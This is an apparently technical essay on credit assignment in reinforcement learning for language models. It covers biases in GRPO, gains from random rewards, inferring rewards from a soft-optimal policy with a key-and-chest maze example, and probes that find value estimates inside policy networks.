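Accidental differences between attempts rarely cancel out within a small group. Suppose the agent can use a lamp that doesn't affect the reward. If one of four attempts succeeds, the update reinforces whatever the agent did with the lamp in that attempt, unless it did the same thing in all four, which has only a 1 in 8 chance. Later updates are as likely to strengthen this habit as to weaken it, because the lamp doesn't affect the reward. Larger batches reduce the problem by averaging over more attempts. Adding a critic with λ = 1 doesn't remove it, because the advantage estimates still include the full return.

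Longer tasks allow more such accidents. Wei and colleagues show that if the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the noise in the basic REINFORCE update has an upper bound proportional to the number of actions. This does not prove that the noise grows that fast, but in their control tasks, measured noise relative to the size of the average update was higher over longer episodes.

A language model can also earn its reward by luck. When a wrong argument happens to end in the right number, GRPO reinforces every token of the argument. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that answering "2" to every problem in a set of 7,500 mathematics problems scores 2.69%. It also gives 20.6% for guessing at random among the ten most common answers. If "2" is the most common answer, no such guess could succeed more than 2.69% of the time, so the 20.6% must be the share of problems that the ten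 answers cover.

### Mistakes followed by recovery

In *Kimi k1.5*, Du and colleagues treat this coarse credit as an advantage. They consider a model that, partway through a solution, can take either a step that leads directly to the answer or one that contains an error. An accurate critic would assign a lower value to the text with the error, so training would penalize that step. They argue that this would be a loss, because the model needs experience making mistakes and recovering from them to solve harder problems. If the score depends only on the final answer, a mistake followed by a successful recovery is rewarded along with the rest of the attempt. Kimi k1.5 therefore has no critic and uses the mean reward of the sampled answers as its baseline.

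The argument is weaker than it looks, as a small calculation shows. Say the correct step leads to a right answer 90% of the time and the mistaken one 30% of the time, and the model takes each equally often. V before the step is 0.6, and an exact critic scores the mistake at 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Critic-free training with a baseline of 0.6 gives the mistake +0.4 when the model recovers and −0.6 when it doesn't. The average is

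0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.3

Critic-free training therefore discourages the mistake just as much on average.

An exact critic would reward recovery too. A step that raises the chance of success from 30% back to 90% would score +0.6. When an attempt recovers from a mistake, training with a critic penalizes the mistake and rewards the correction, while critic-free training gives both +0.4. Rewarding both might teach a network to produce them together, as a general pattern of trying something and then checking it. Du and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis. *VAPO* and Open-Reasoner-Zero both trained models with critics to reason at length, which suggests that a critic is not an obstacle to long reasoning.

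A policy trained without a learned critic can come to produce a step that usually makes success less likely, because that step happened to precede a success. The effect disappears when averaged over enough attempts, but a language model rarely makes the same mistake in the same context often enough for this to happen.

### Biases from dividing by length and difficulty

Liu and colleagues traced two biases in GRPO to the divisions in its formula. Unlike noise, these biases do not average out in the long run.

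The first bias comes from dividing an answer's score by its length. If two wrong answers each score −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token of the short answer receives −0.01 and each token of the long one receives −0.001. The policy is therefore penalized less per token for long wrong answers, and useless text in them is more likely to persist. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones.

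The second bias concerns problem difficulty and comes from dividing by the standard deviation. With eight attempts at a problem, the division doubles the scores if four are correct and triples them if only one is. It therefore increases the weight of problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed by a factor of about 1.5 relative to evenly split ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, states that these problems get larger scores. The single odd answer does get a larger score, 2.65 compared with 1 in an evenly split group, but the average size of the scores is smaller, at 0.66 compared with 1.

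Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with each method, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours on eight GPUs.

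Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues also found self-reflective phrases such as "wait" in the base model's answers before any reinforcement learning, and the trained model's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained these phrases.

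The length bias does not come from the absence of a critic. PPO uses a critic, and Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of it, including the one in Open-Reasoner-Zero. The published PPO formula does not contain this division.

Later tests showed little difference in accuracy between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and standard GRPO scored 52.6% in one run. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% with Dr. GRPO and 42.8% with GRPO across eight benchmarks. Neither result contradicts the original claim, which was mainly that Dr. GRPO produces shorter answers at equal accuracy.

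Removing the standard deviation is more controversial. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by it as a way to adapt the update size to each prompt, and cites repeated reports that it makes training more stable. Wei and colleagues oppose the division for tasks with continuous rewards, where groups whose attempts earn almost the same reward can get far too much weight.

### Gains from random rewards

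Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, asked how much of the improvement from GRPO depends on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

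The model's style changed along with its score. Before training, about 65% of its solutions contained code reasoning, in which the model wrote out a program and worked through it without running it. After training with uninformative rewards, more than 90% did. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, notes on his site Interconnects that code reasoning also correlated with higher accuracy during training. Random rewards had strengthened a habit that happened to be useful. The same training often had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other model families.

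Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they are unrelated to what the policy did. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect they do have to clipping. PPO's upper limit on a token's probability is 1.2 times its starting value, and above that limit negative scores still count and pull the probability back down. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. It can still fall below the lower limit, where positive scores pull it back up. Clipping therefore tends to protect whatever the model already does most of the time.

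*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to produce the gains. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model, because an accurate model produces few wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce by accident.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes gains made without correct rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also reports that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a new, uncontaminated benchmark.

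A third objection concerns the starting scores, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found to differ from official or standardized results in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. Liu and colleagues found that the same Qwen model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual prompt format and 69.0% with no format, a difference of 18.4 points without any training. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original team found a meaningless prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore come from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

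None of these explanations covers all the evidence. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two versions of OLMo 2, one saved shortly before and one shortly after the start of a late phase of pretraining on more specialized text. Both received the same stored answers and random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The test problems were synthetic, so contamination is unlikely to be the whole cause. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference between the two versions, because both received identical answers and rewards.

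In another experiment, the prompts contained only a mathematics instruction and random tokens in place of the question. The best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities that a model already has but does not fully use. Results varied widely from run to run, so the best runs make this effect look more reliable than it is.

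*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whichever explanation is right, code reasoning rose to over 90% under rewards that had nothing to do with it. Someone who examined only the finished model would find a strong, apparently purposeful disposition to reason in code, and could easily conclude that training had rewarded it for leading to correct answers.

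## What a finished policy reveals about the purpose of its actions

Someone who has only a finished policy can see how likely it is to take each action. To find out what those actions were for, they have to infer the reward from the probabilities, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest case is a soft-optimal policy, which best balances earning reward against staying close to a reference policy. For this kind of policy, one equation relates the action probabilities to the rewards and the critic's values, and it shows exactly which information is missing from the probabilities.

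### From rewards to probabilities

Many language-model projects penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each action, the agent then receives

r − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

where π_ref is the reference policy, β sets the price of departing from it and log is the natural logarithm.

Assume that each action leads to a single known next state and that later rewards count in full. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s with the penalties included. Taking action a is then worth Q(s, a) = r + V(next), and the agent picks its probabilities to maximise

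Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the action's worth and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) over all actions. Putting this back into the expression above gives V(s) = β log Z(s). Taking logarithms and replacing Q with r + V(next) gives the identity

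β log(π / π_ref) = r + V(next) − V(now)

The right-hand side is the one-step score δ from actor-critic training. Training normally uses this score once and discards it, but a soft-optimal policy retains it in its probabilities, so anyone who also has the reference policy can calculate it. Below, we call the left-hand side the scaled log-ratio.

In the key-and-chest maze, set β to 0.5 and let the reference policy take each action half the time. At "chest with key", opening is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, so

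V(chest with key) = 0.5 log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 0.717

V is 0 at "chest without key", where nothing pays. The same formula gives V(start) = 0.477. The policy takes the key with probability 0.81 and opens the chest with probability 0.88. Its scaled log-ratios for those two actions are

take the key: 0.5 log(0.81/0.5) = 0.240 = 0 + 0.717 − 0.477

open the chest: 0.5 log(0.88/0.5) = 0.283 = 1 + 0 − 0.717

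The log-ratios, computed from unrounded probabilities, add up to 0.523. This is the total reward, 1, minus V(start), because the value of the state in between cancels. The same cancellation occurs on every route. The sum is −0.477 if the agent takes the key and leaves the chest shut (0.240 − 0.717), and also if it skips the key.

An observer who knows β can therefore calculate from the policy alone that an episode in which the chest is opened is worth exactly 1 more than one in which it is not. The calculation does not show which step of the episode was rewarded.

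### Three rewards with one policy

The table compares the original reward with two others. All three produce the same soft-optimal policy.

| Action | Probability | Original reward | Reward at every step | Reward for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0.81 | 0 | 0.240 | 1 |
| Skip the key | 0.19 | 0 | −0.477 | 0 |
| Open the chest with the key | 0.88 | 1 | 0.283 | 0 |
| Leave the chest with the key | 0.12 | 0 | −0.717 | −1 |
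| Either action without the key | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "reward at every step" column treats the scaled log-ratios as rewards. In the last column, the agent receives the full reward as soon as it takes the key and loses it if it leaves the chest shut. Taking the key is then the only action that earns reward, whereas under the original reward it is only a means. The probabilities do not distinguish the two cases.

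One could fairly object that an agent that may have to return its reward for the key hardly values keys for their own sake. An agent that received an unconditional reward of 1 for the key and nothing for the chest would take the key 88% of the time but open the chest only half the time. If the key and the chest each carried an unconditional reward of 1, it would take the key 97% of the time. The policy in the table rules out both reward schemes, but only because the agent can leave the chest shut. If the chest opened automatically when the agent arrived with the key, rewarding the key and rewarding the open chest would produce identical policies, without the agent ever having to return a reward.

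An observer can also identify the source of the reward by making assumptions about it. Suppose the observer knows that skipping the key gives no reward and that neither action at "chest without key" does either. The remaining rewards then depend on one unknown number, x: taking the key gives x, opening the chest gives 1 − x, and leaving it gives −x. If no reward can be negative, x must be 0 and the chest is the source. This conclusion depends on the assumption, however, because the policy fits every other x equally well.

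The alternatives in the table are examples of potential-based shaping, which assigns each state an arbitrary number Φ(s), with 0 at the end of the episode, and adds Φ(next) − Φ(now) to every reward. The intermediate terms cancel along each route, so the total reward of every complete episode from the same start changes by the same amount. Setting Φ to 1 at "chest with key" and 0 elsewhere gives the last column, and setting Φ equal to V gives the "reward at every step" column.

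Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping as a way to guide a learning agent without changing what it should finally do. They traced some well-known failures to extra rewards that were not potential-based. For instance, an agent that earns a small reward for picking up a key and loses nothing by dropping it can keep doing both to collect more reward. Potential-based shaping takes away as much reward for dropping the key as it gives for picking it up. The paper also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, no reward change apart from potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

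Shaping can move the key's worth out of the critic and into the reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a potential Φ close to the best achievable values, since it draws the agent towards good states early. According to the slides, if Φ equals those values exactly, the shaped value of every state is 0.

### Policy and critic together

Rearranging the identity gives the reward for each action:

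r = β log(π / π_ref) + V(now) − V(next)

With the original critic, the two steps come out as

take the key: 0.240 + 0.477 − 0.717 = 0

open the chest: 0.283 + 0.717 − 0 = 1

and both skipping the key and leaving the chest come out at 0. The chest is the source of the reward, and the key is a means. If training had used the reward for the key, the critic would have had −0.283 at "chest with key", and the same formula would have returned 1 for the key, 0 for opening and −1 for leaving.

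The critic alone could not have shown this, because a chest that gives a reward of 0.717 whether or not the agent opens it would produce exactly the same values at every state. The policy rules out that chest, since an agent facing it would open it only half the time.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves the general result. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of value for each state, there is exactly one reward for which the policy is soft-optimal and those values are correct. The paper proves this for endless tasks with discounting and gives the same formula for tasks of fixed length. It rewards agents for randomness instead of penalizing them for departing from a reference policy, but with a uniform reference the two differ only by a constant per action.

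They also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one per state, which is also how many numbers a critic stores. In the maze there are six rewards, three independent probabilities and three missing values.

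An observer who knows the reward can recover the critic's values from the policy by using the identity in reverse. If reward comes only at the end of the episode, the log-ratio of taking the key equals the rise in value from the start to the chest, 0.240. The log-ratios sum to 0.523 over the whole episode, so with a known reward of 1, V(start) must be 0.477, and V(chest with key) follows. In principle, then, an observer could work out how much each step helped a soft-optimal language model trained on a known final score without using a critic. An observer who doesn't know the reward rule would still need the critic to find out what the steps helped achieve.

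*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how much different objects reveal about a reward. A function Q that scores actions reveals more than a soft-optimal policy, because an observer can compute V from Q and subtract V at the next state from Q to get the reward. In the maze, Q for taking the key and V at the next state are both 0.717, so the reward for taking the key is 0. An observer with such a critic could identify the chest without the policy.

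Even then, some ambiguity remains when actions have random results. Suppose the key jams half the time. Trying to open a chest that gives a reward of 2 when it opens and 0 when the key jams has the same Q as trying one that gives 1 either way. Skalse and colleagues call replacing one such reward with the other S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state, and show that it changes neither Q nor a soft-optimal policy. Combining policy and critic therefore recovers only the average reward for an action.

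### How errors in the critic change the answer

All of this assumes an accurate critic, because underestimating the value of a means makes it look partly like an end. If the critic estimated V(chest with key) as 0.5 instead of 0.717, the formula would assign 0.217 to the key and 0.783 to opening the chest.

A critic that gives the start and "chest with key" the same value is worse. The two values cancel, so the formula credits the key with its full log-ratio of 0.240, as it would without a critic. This matters in practice because researchers have found this kind of error, value flattening, in PPO critics for language models.

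The critic's predictions must also include the penalties. A critic that predicts only the chance of opening the chest would give 0.71 at the start and 0.88 at the chest, and the formula would return 0.07 for the key and 1.16 for opening. Opening the chest still gets most of the credit, but these numbers no longer match the rewards actually given. Using the wrong β causes a worse error. An observer who assumes β is 1 doubles every log-ratio, which again credits the key with 0.240.

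### When the policy hardly ever deviates

The probabilities of actions the policy rarely takes contain much of the information, and they shrink as the policy becomes more deterministic. At β = 0.1, the soft-optimal agent skips the key about once in 11,000 visits. Someone with the network can read that probability directly, but someone who only watches the agent might wait a long time to see it skip the key. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that errors in estimating the policy carry over into the reward reconstructed from it.

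A policy that always takes the key and always opens the chest yields only inequalities:

r(open) ≥ r(leave)

r(take) + V(chest with key) ≥ r(skip) + V(chest without key)

The reward could now be 5 for the key and 0.01 for the chest, with none of the key's reward taken back later, so the policy no longer rules out that the agent values keys unconditionally. A reward of 0 for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Cao and colleagues mention this case to show how little we can infer about an agent that has no reason to randomise.

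Skalse and colleagues rule out the all-zero reward by considering a policy that takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so any action it never takes must be worse. Even this policy shows only which actions are best, not how much better they are.

A critic helps more when the optimal policy is deterministic than in the soft case. For every action such a policy takes, the reward is V(now) − V(next). With values of 1 at the start, 1 at "chest with key" and 0 at the end, the reward was 0 for the key and 1 for the chest. The observer can recover the rewards along the agent's route without knowing β, but gets only upper limits on the rewards for actions the agent avoids. Well-trained policies are often close to deterministic, so deleting an accurate critic can remove most of the remaining evidence about where the reward came from.

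### Behaviour in other environments

Without a critic, an observer can look for a situation in which the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. For example, the observer can shorten the maze so that the episode ends right after the agent takes or skips the key, then train an agent in the new maze with the same reward rule. Under the original reward, neither action earns a reward, and the agent takes the key 50% of the time. It takes the key 81% of the time with the reward at every step, and 88% of the time with the reward for the key.

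An observer can work out the key's instrumental worth by comparing the two mazes, without seeing the critic. In the full maze, where both immediate and later reward count, the log-odds of taking the key show that taking it is worth 0.717 more than skipping it. In the short maze, where only immediate reward counts, the difference is 0. The whole 0.717 must therefore come from later reward, and it equals the gap between the critic's values for the two chest states.

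Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. Different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough. For example, an agent that ignored all later reward would behave in the full maze just as the short maze requires. In some fixed-length tasks, a single agent can be enough if the reward rule stays the same throughout. The agent acts for immediate reward near its deadline, so comparing that behaviour with its earlier behaviour helps to separate means from ends.

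*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when a second environment does not help. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second produces the same altered reward, observing both policies does not rule that reward out. For example, a second maze with the same layout but repainted walls adds no information.

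The estimated worth is unreliable when the two environments differ only slightly. Suppose that in the second maze, the episode ends early 5% of the time after the agent takes the key. The agent's preference for the key then changes by only 5% of the worth that lies beyond it, so an error of 0.01 in measuring the preference becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimated worth. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that errors in the estimated policies can ruin the reconstruction if the two environments are too alike.

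A more basic difficulty with applying this method to a finished policy is that the theorems assume each agent has fully adapted to its environment. A trained policy moved into the short maze without further training has not. It may still take the key 81% of the time simply because it hasn't been retrained, and the theorem would then imply that keys were rewarded. Using the method properly would require retraining the policy with the original reward rule, and anyone who can do that can usually just look up the rule.

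The ambiguity matters most when people want to predict behaviour in a new setting. Cao and colleagues compare the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that past behaviour is a poor guide once economic policy changes, because people adapt. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that, for a broad class of regularised agents, a recovered reward transfers to new dynamics only if the observer has identified it up to a constant.

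Skalse and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result for rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, as well as on the action. When an action leads somewhere new in the second environment, evidence from the first environment alone places no limit on what the reward might be there. For example, if taking the key always led to the chest, an observer can't infer from the agent's behavior what the reward would be if the key opened a trapdoor. If the reward instead depends only on the state and the action, as Cao and colleagues assume, whatever an observer learns about the key still applies in the second environment.

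### Language models as action-value functions

The identity is simple to apply to language models, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, without a critic or a separate reward model. DPO widens the gap between the summed log-ratios of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Both answers start from the same prompt, so V(start) cancels and, if the model is soft-optimal, the gap equals the difference in total reward.

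Rafailov and colleagues show that the identity also holds for single tokens. They prove that in this setting each reward function matches exactly one optimal Q function, and conclude that any language model is soft-optimal for some reward. The formula produces a reward even for a model that was trained without one or has random weights, so an observer needs separate evidence that the recovered reward had anything to do with training.

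The missing values can't be reliably calculated from a language model's logits, the raw scores it computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Under the interpretation by Rafailov and colleagues, these logits are Q values (with a term for the reference policy included), and V follows from their overall level. But adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The policy-gradient and DPO losses depend only on probabilities, so they never push that level towards the correct value, and a V calculated from it would be largely arbitrary.

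To see whether log-ratios assign credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the tokens with the false statements, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. They present this as an early qualitative sign of sensible credit assignment. The example doesn't test instrumental worth, because a wrong salary is bad in itself, whether or not it leads to anything worse.

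Rafailov and colleagues also tested search. For a soft-optimal policy, searching for the continuation with the best combination of reward and future value is equivalent to searching for the most probable one. When they kept the five most probable partial summaries at each stage instead of one, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference rose by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered their quality. They interpret this as over-optimising an imperfect reward, which is plausible, but the result also shows that the log-ratios are reliable only close to what the model would write anyway.

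### Choosing reasoning steps by log-ratio

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, test this more directly on reasoning. They gave three models problems from MATH-500. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next step, and a scoring rule chose one. One rule chose the candidate whose log-probability had risen most between the base model and the trained model. All four candidates continue the same text, so V(now) is the same for each, and in a soft-optimal model this rule would select the step with the highest reward plus future value.

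It averaged 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. A probe that used the model's internal activations to estimate whether a step had improved the chance of success reached 72.3%.

Most of the shortfall against random choice comes from one model, which scored 69.8% with the log-ratio and 77.3% with random choice. On the other two models, the methods were level or half a point apart. Random choice also beat the ordinary method of always taking the most probable token by 4.8 points on average, so the baselines are erratic, and the results are averages over only three runs. This is too little evidence to conclude that log-ratios are harmful, but they gave no detectable help in choosing steps, although in theory they should have. The probe was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, so its lead doesn't prove that the log-ratio missed available information.

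The same quantity seems to work better on finished answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO models are good at telling good answers from bad ones on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models. DPO directly trains the summed log-ratio of a whole answer, but the way that sum is divided among the steps is correct only if the model is close to soft-optimal.

Ordinary policy-gradient training gives little reason to expect that. In the maze, one average update to the untrained agent, with a learning rate of 1, raises the preference for taking the key over skipping it by 1/4. It raises the preference for opening the chest over leaving it by the same amount, even though opening the chest improves the expected reward by 1 and taking the key by only 1/2. The two preferences grow equally because the agent reaches "chest with key" in only half of its episodes, so training corrects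 its behaviour there half as often. Until training converges, a log-ratio depends on how often the agent practised an action as well as how much the action was worth.

Log-ratios also reflect changes that had nothing to do with worth. For example, code reasoning became more common under random rewards, and by the formula that rise would count as evidence that code reasoning had earned a reward or led to one.

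## Value estimates inside the policy network

Log-ratios use only a policy's output probabilities. The network computes those probabilities from thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. These could include an estimate of how well the episode is going, even after engineers have deleted the critic.

A policy network can "contain value estimates" in three senses. The first is that a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations, can decode value from them. The second is that the network uses the estimates to choose actions, so raising or lowering an estimate would change its actions to match. The third is that the network stores each estimate together with the source of the value, so its estimate for holding the key depends on the chest in particular.

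Decoding is the easiest of these to demonstrate, but it implies neither of the others. Suppose a trained policy for the key-and-chest maze has an activation that equals 1 when the agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't. The correct values of the two chest states are also 1 and 0, so a probe could predict them perfectly from this activation. But the activation may record only whether the agent holds the key, and the rest of the network may never use it as an estimate of value.

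### What acting requires

Garcin and McInroe use the example of an assembly line to explain why an actor might not need value information. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The number of parts, their order and their specifications vary from level to level.

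A perfect actor only has to tell whether to accept or reject the current part, while a perfect critic has to track how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1, V is 10 with ten parts to go and 3 with three to go, whether or not the current part is defective. The number of parts left doesn't help the actor decide whether the current one is defective.

Garcin and McInroe call a representation optimal if it is the most compressed one that still allows the best possible performance. By this definition, an optimal actor representation for the trained key-and-chest agent leaves out exactly the information that makes up the key's worth. At "chest without key", opening and leaving both earn 0, so the actor can open the chest in both chest states without distinguishing them. The critic has to distinguish them because V is 1 with the key and 0 without it.

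Ordinary training does not force a network to compress this far, so researchers have to measure how much value information an actor keeps. Garcin and McInroe measured this in Procgen, a set of 16 games used to test how well agents cope with new levels. Their measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how PPO agents changed when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

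| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Both columns use the shared network as their reference, so they can be compared directly. The separate actor ended up with nearly as much value information as the separate critic, which is surprising because nothing trained that actor to predict value.

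In the last row, however, the actor lost almost all the information that connects one observation to the next, while the critic's share more than quadrupled. An agent needs this information to work out what a key leads to. Deleting the critic from these agents would leave a policy whose activations still contain a good deal of information about the return, but very little about which observation follows which.

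### How the separate actor gained value information

When the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic can affect the actor only through the advantages used in policy updates. Garcin and McInroe consider two ways these advantages could increase the actor's value information. The advantages might train the actor to extract from each observation what the critic extracts, or they might change which states the agent visits, so that its observations already contain more value information.

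To test these explanations, they calculated the share of the available value information that the actor extracts:

share = I(Z; V) / I(O; V)

I stands for mutual information, Z is the actor's representation, O is the observation and V is the future return. If the actor had become better at extracting value information, it would have extracted a larger share of what the observations contain. That share did not change significantly when the networks were separated, but the amount of value information in the observations rose. For example, an actor that always extracts half of the available information gets 0.5 units from observations that contain 1 unit and 0.685 from observations that contain 1.37, a 37% gain without any improvement in the actor.

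Garcin and McInroe conclude that the critic steers the agent towards data that suits the critic's learning. Better play could explain some of the change in the data, since a better policy would also visit different states, but it can't explain all of it. When they gave the critic an additional objective, MICo, which arranges states according to differences in their value, the value information in the observations usually rose even though the agents generally scored worse. They tested only algorithms with critics, so it is unknown whether an agent trained on group averages would gather less informative data.

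Engineers can also train value information into the actor deliberately, which researchers call value distillation. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO, alternates ordinary policy updates with an auxiliary phase. In that phase, it adds a value head to the actor and minimises

(predicted value − target value)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

averaged over a large batch. The first term trains the actor's layers to predict value. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to penalize changes in behaviour. The result is a network that computes more about value while acting almost as before.

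Earlier studies disagreed about whether training the actor to predict value helps. It might not help in the assembly line, where high values occur only in levels with many parts. An actor that learns to predict value there may learn to recognise particular training levels, which is no help in new ones. In the experiments by Garcin and McInroe, value distillation increased both the actor's information about value and its performance only when it used large, varied batches. The extra updates were the main reason the actor encoded more about which level it was in.

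PPO also improved when Garcin and McInroe separated its networks, which ends value distillation. They suggest that the actor benefits from any information that holds across levels, whether or not it concerns value. If so, value information in a policy may often be a by-product of good general features, and a policy can act well without much of it.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Unlike these agents, language models have learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Xu and colleagues looked for value estimates in a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call each number a neuron.

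Xu and colleagues' probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units that takes the hidden state of one layer and outputs a predicted score. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, as one would train a critic. Then they ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The predictions stayed about as accurate with fewer than 1% of the neurons left. They call the remaining ones value neurons.

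Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the chance that a problem the model later solves gets a higher prediction than one it later fails. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written any of its answer, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The figures for value neurons also come from whichever level of pruning worked best, which inflates them. At the end of the answer, AUC was mostly above 0.8.

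Probing before the answer or at its end reveals little about instrumental worth. Before the answer, the probe mainly predicts whether the problem is too hard for the model, and at the end it predicts whether the finished answer is right. In the maze, these positions correspond to the start and to the moment after the agent has acted at the chest, but the key's instrumental worth lies between them.

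Xu and colleagues used a second probe to examine the steps in between. They restarted the model several times from the end of each paragraph of a solution and measured how often it reached the right answer. The probe learned to predict how much this success rate had changed since the previous paragraph, which is close to the one-step score δ that a critic supplies. They call the neurons this probe relies on dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. In their examples, one such neuron peaked when the model found a critical step and dipped when it made a mistake.

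The average results are weaker than the examples. Across all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.28 (1 would be a perfect match) for paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3. It fell to 0.15 when the threshold was 0.1. The best layers presumably do better, since a probe on the best layer worked well for choosing reasoning steps in the search test where log-ratios failed.

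The probes also transfer to other problems to some extent. Xu and colleagues trained both probes on MATH-500 and applied them to GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The value probe reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for question length. Choosing steps with the dopamine probe gave 94.4% correct answers, compared with 90.7% for choosing at random. The probes therefore learned more than features specific to MATH-500, although both sets are mathematics.

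### A linear probe in place of a critic

Choi and colleagues use a simpler probe to set the baseline in POISE, their training method. The probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's average score on a prompt. Its inputs are the hidden states averaged over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and three measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token.

A linear probe is a weighted sum and can do very little computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the information must already be present in an easily readable form. Choi and colleagues also tried larger, nonlinear probes, and none achieved a higher correlation.

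The linear probe and a separately trained critic, which started as a copy of the policy, learned from the same 4,096 examples and then predicted the average score of eight attempts at each new prompt. The probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the measured averages in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and had a lower average error in 16. The table gives six of the 20, including the two in which the critic did better on both measures.

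| Model and task | Critic: correlation | Probe: correlation | Critic: error | Probe: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.262 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.499 | 0.234 |
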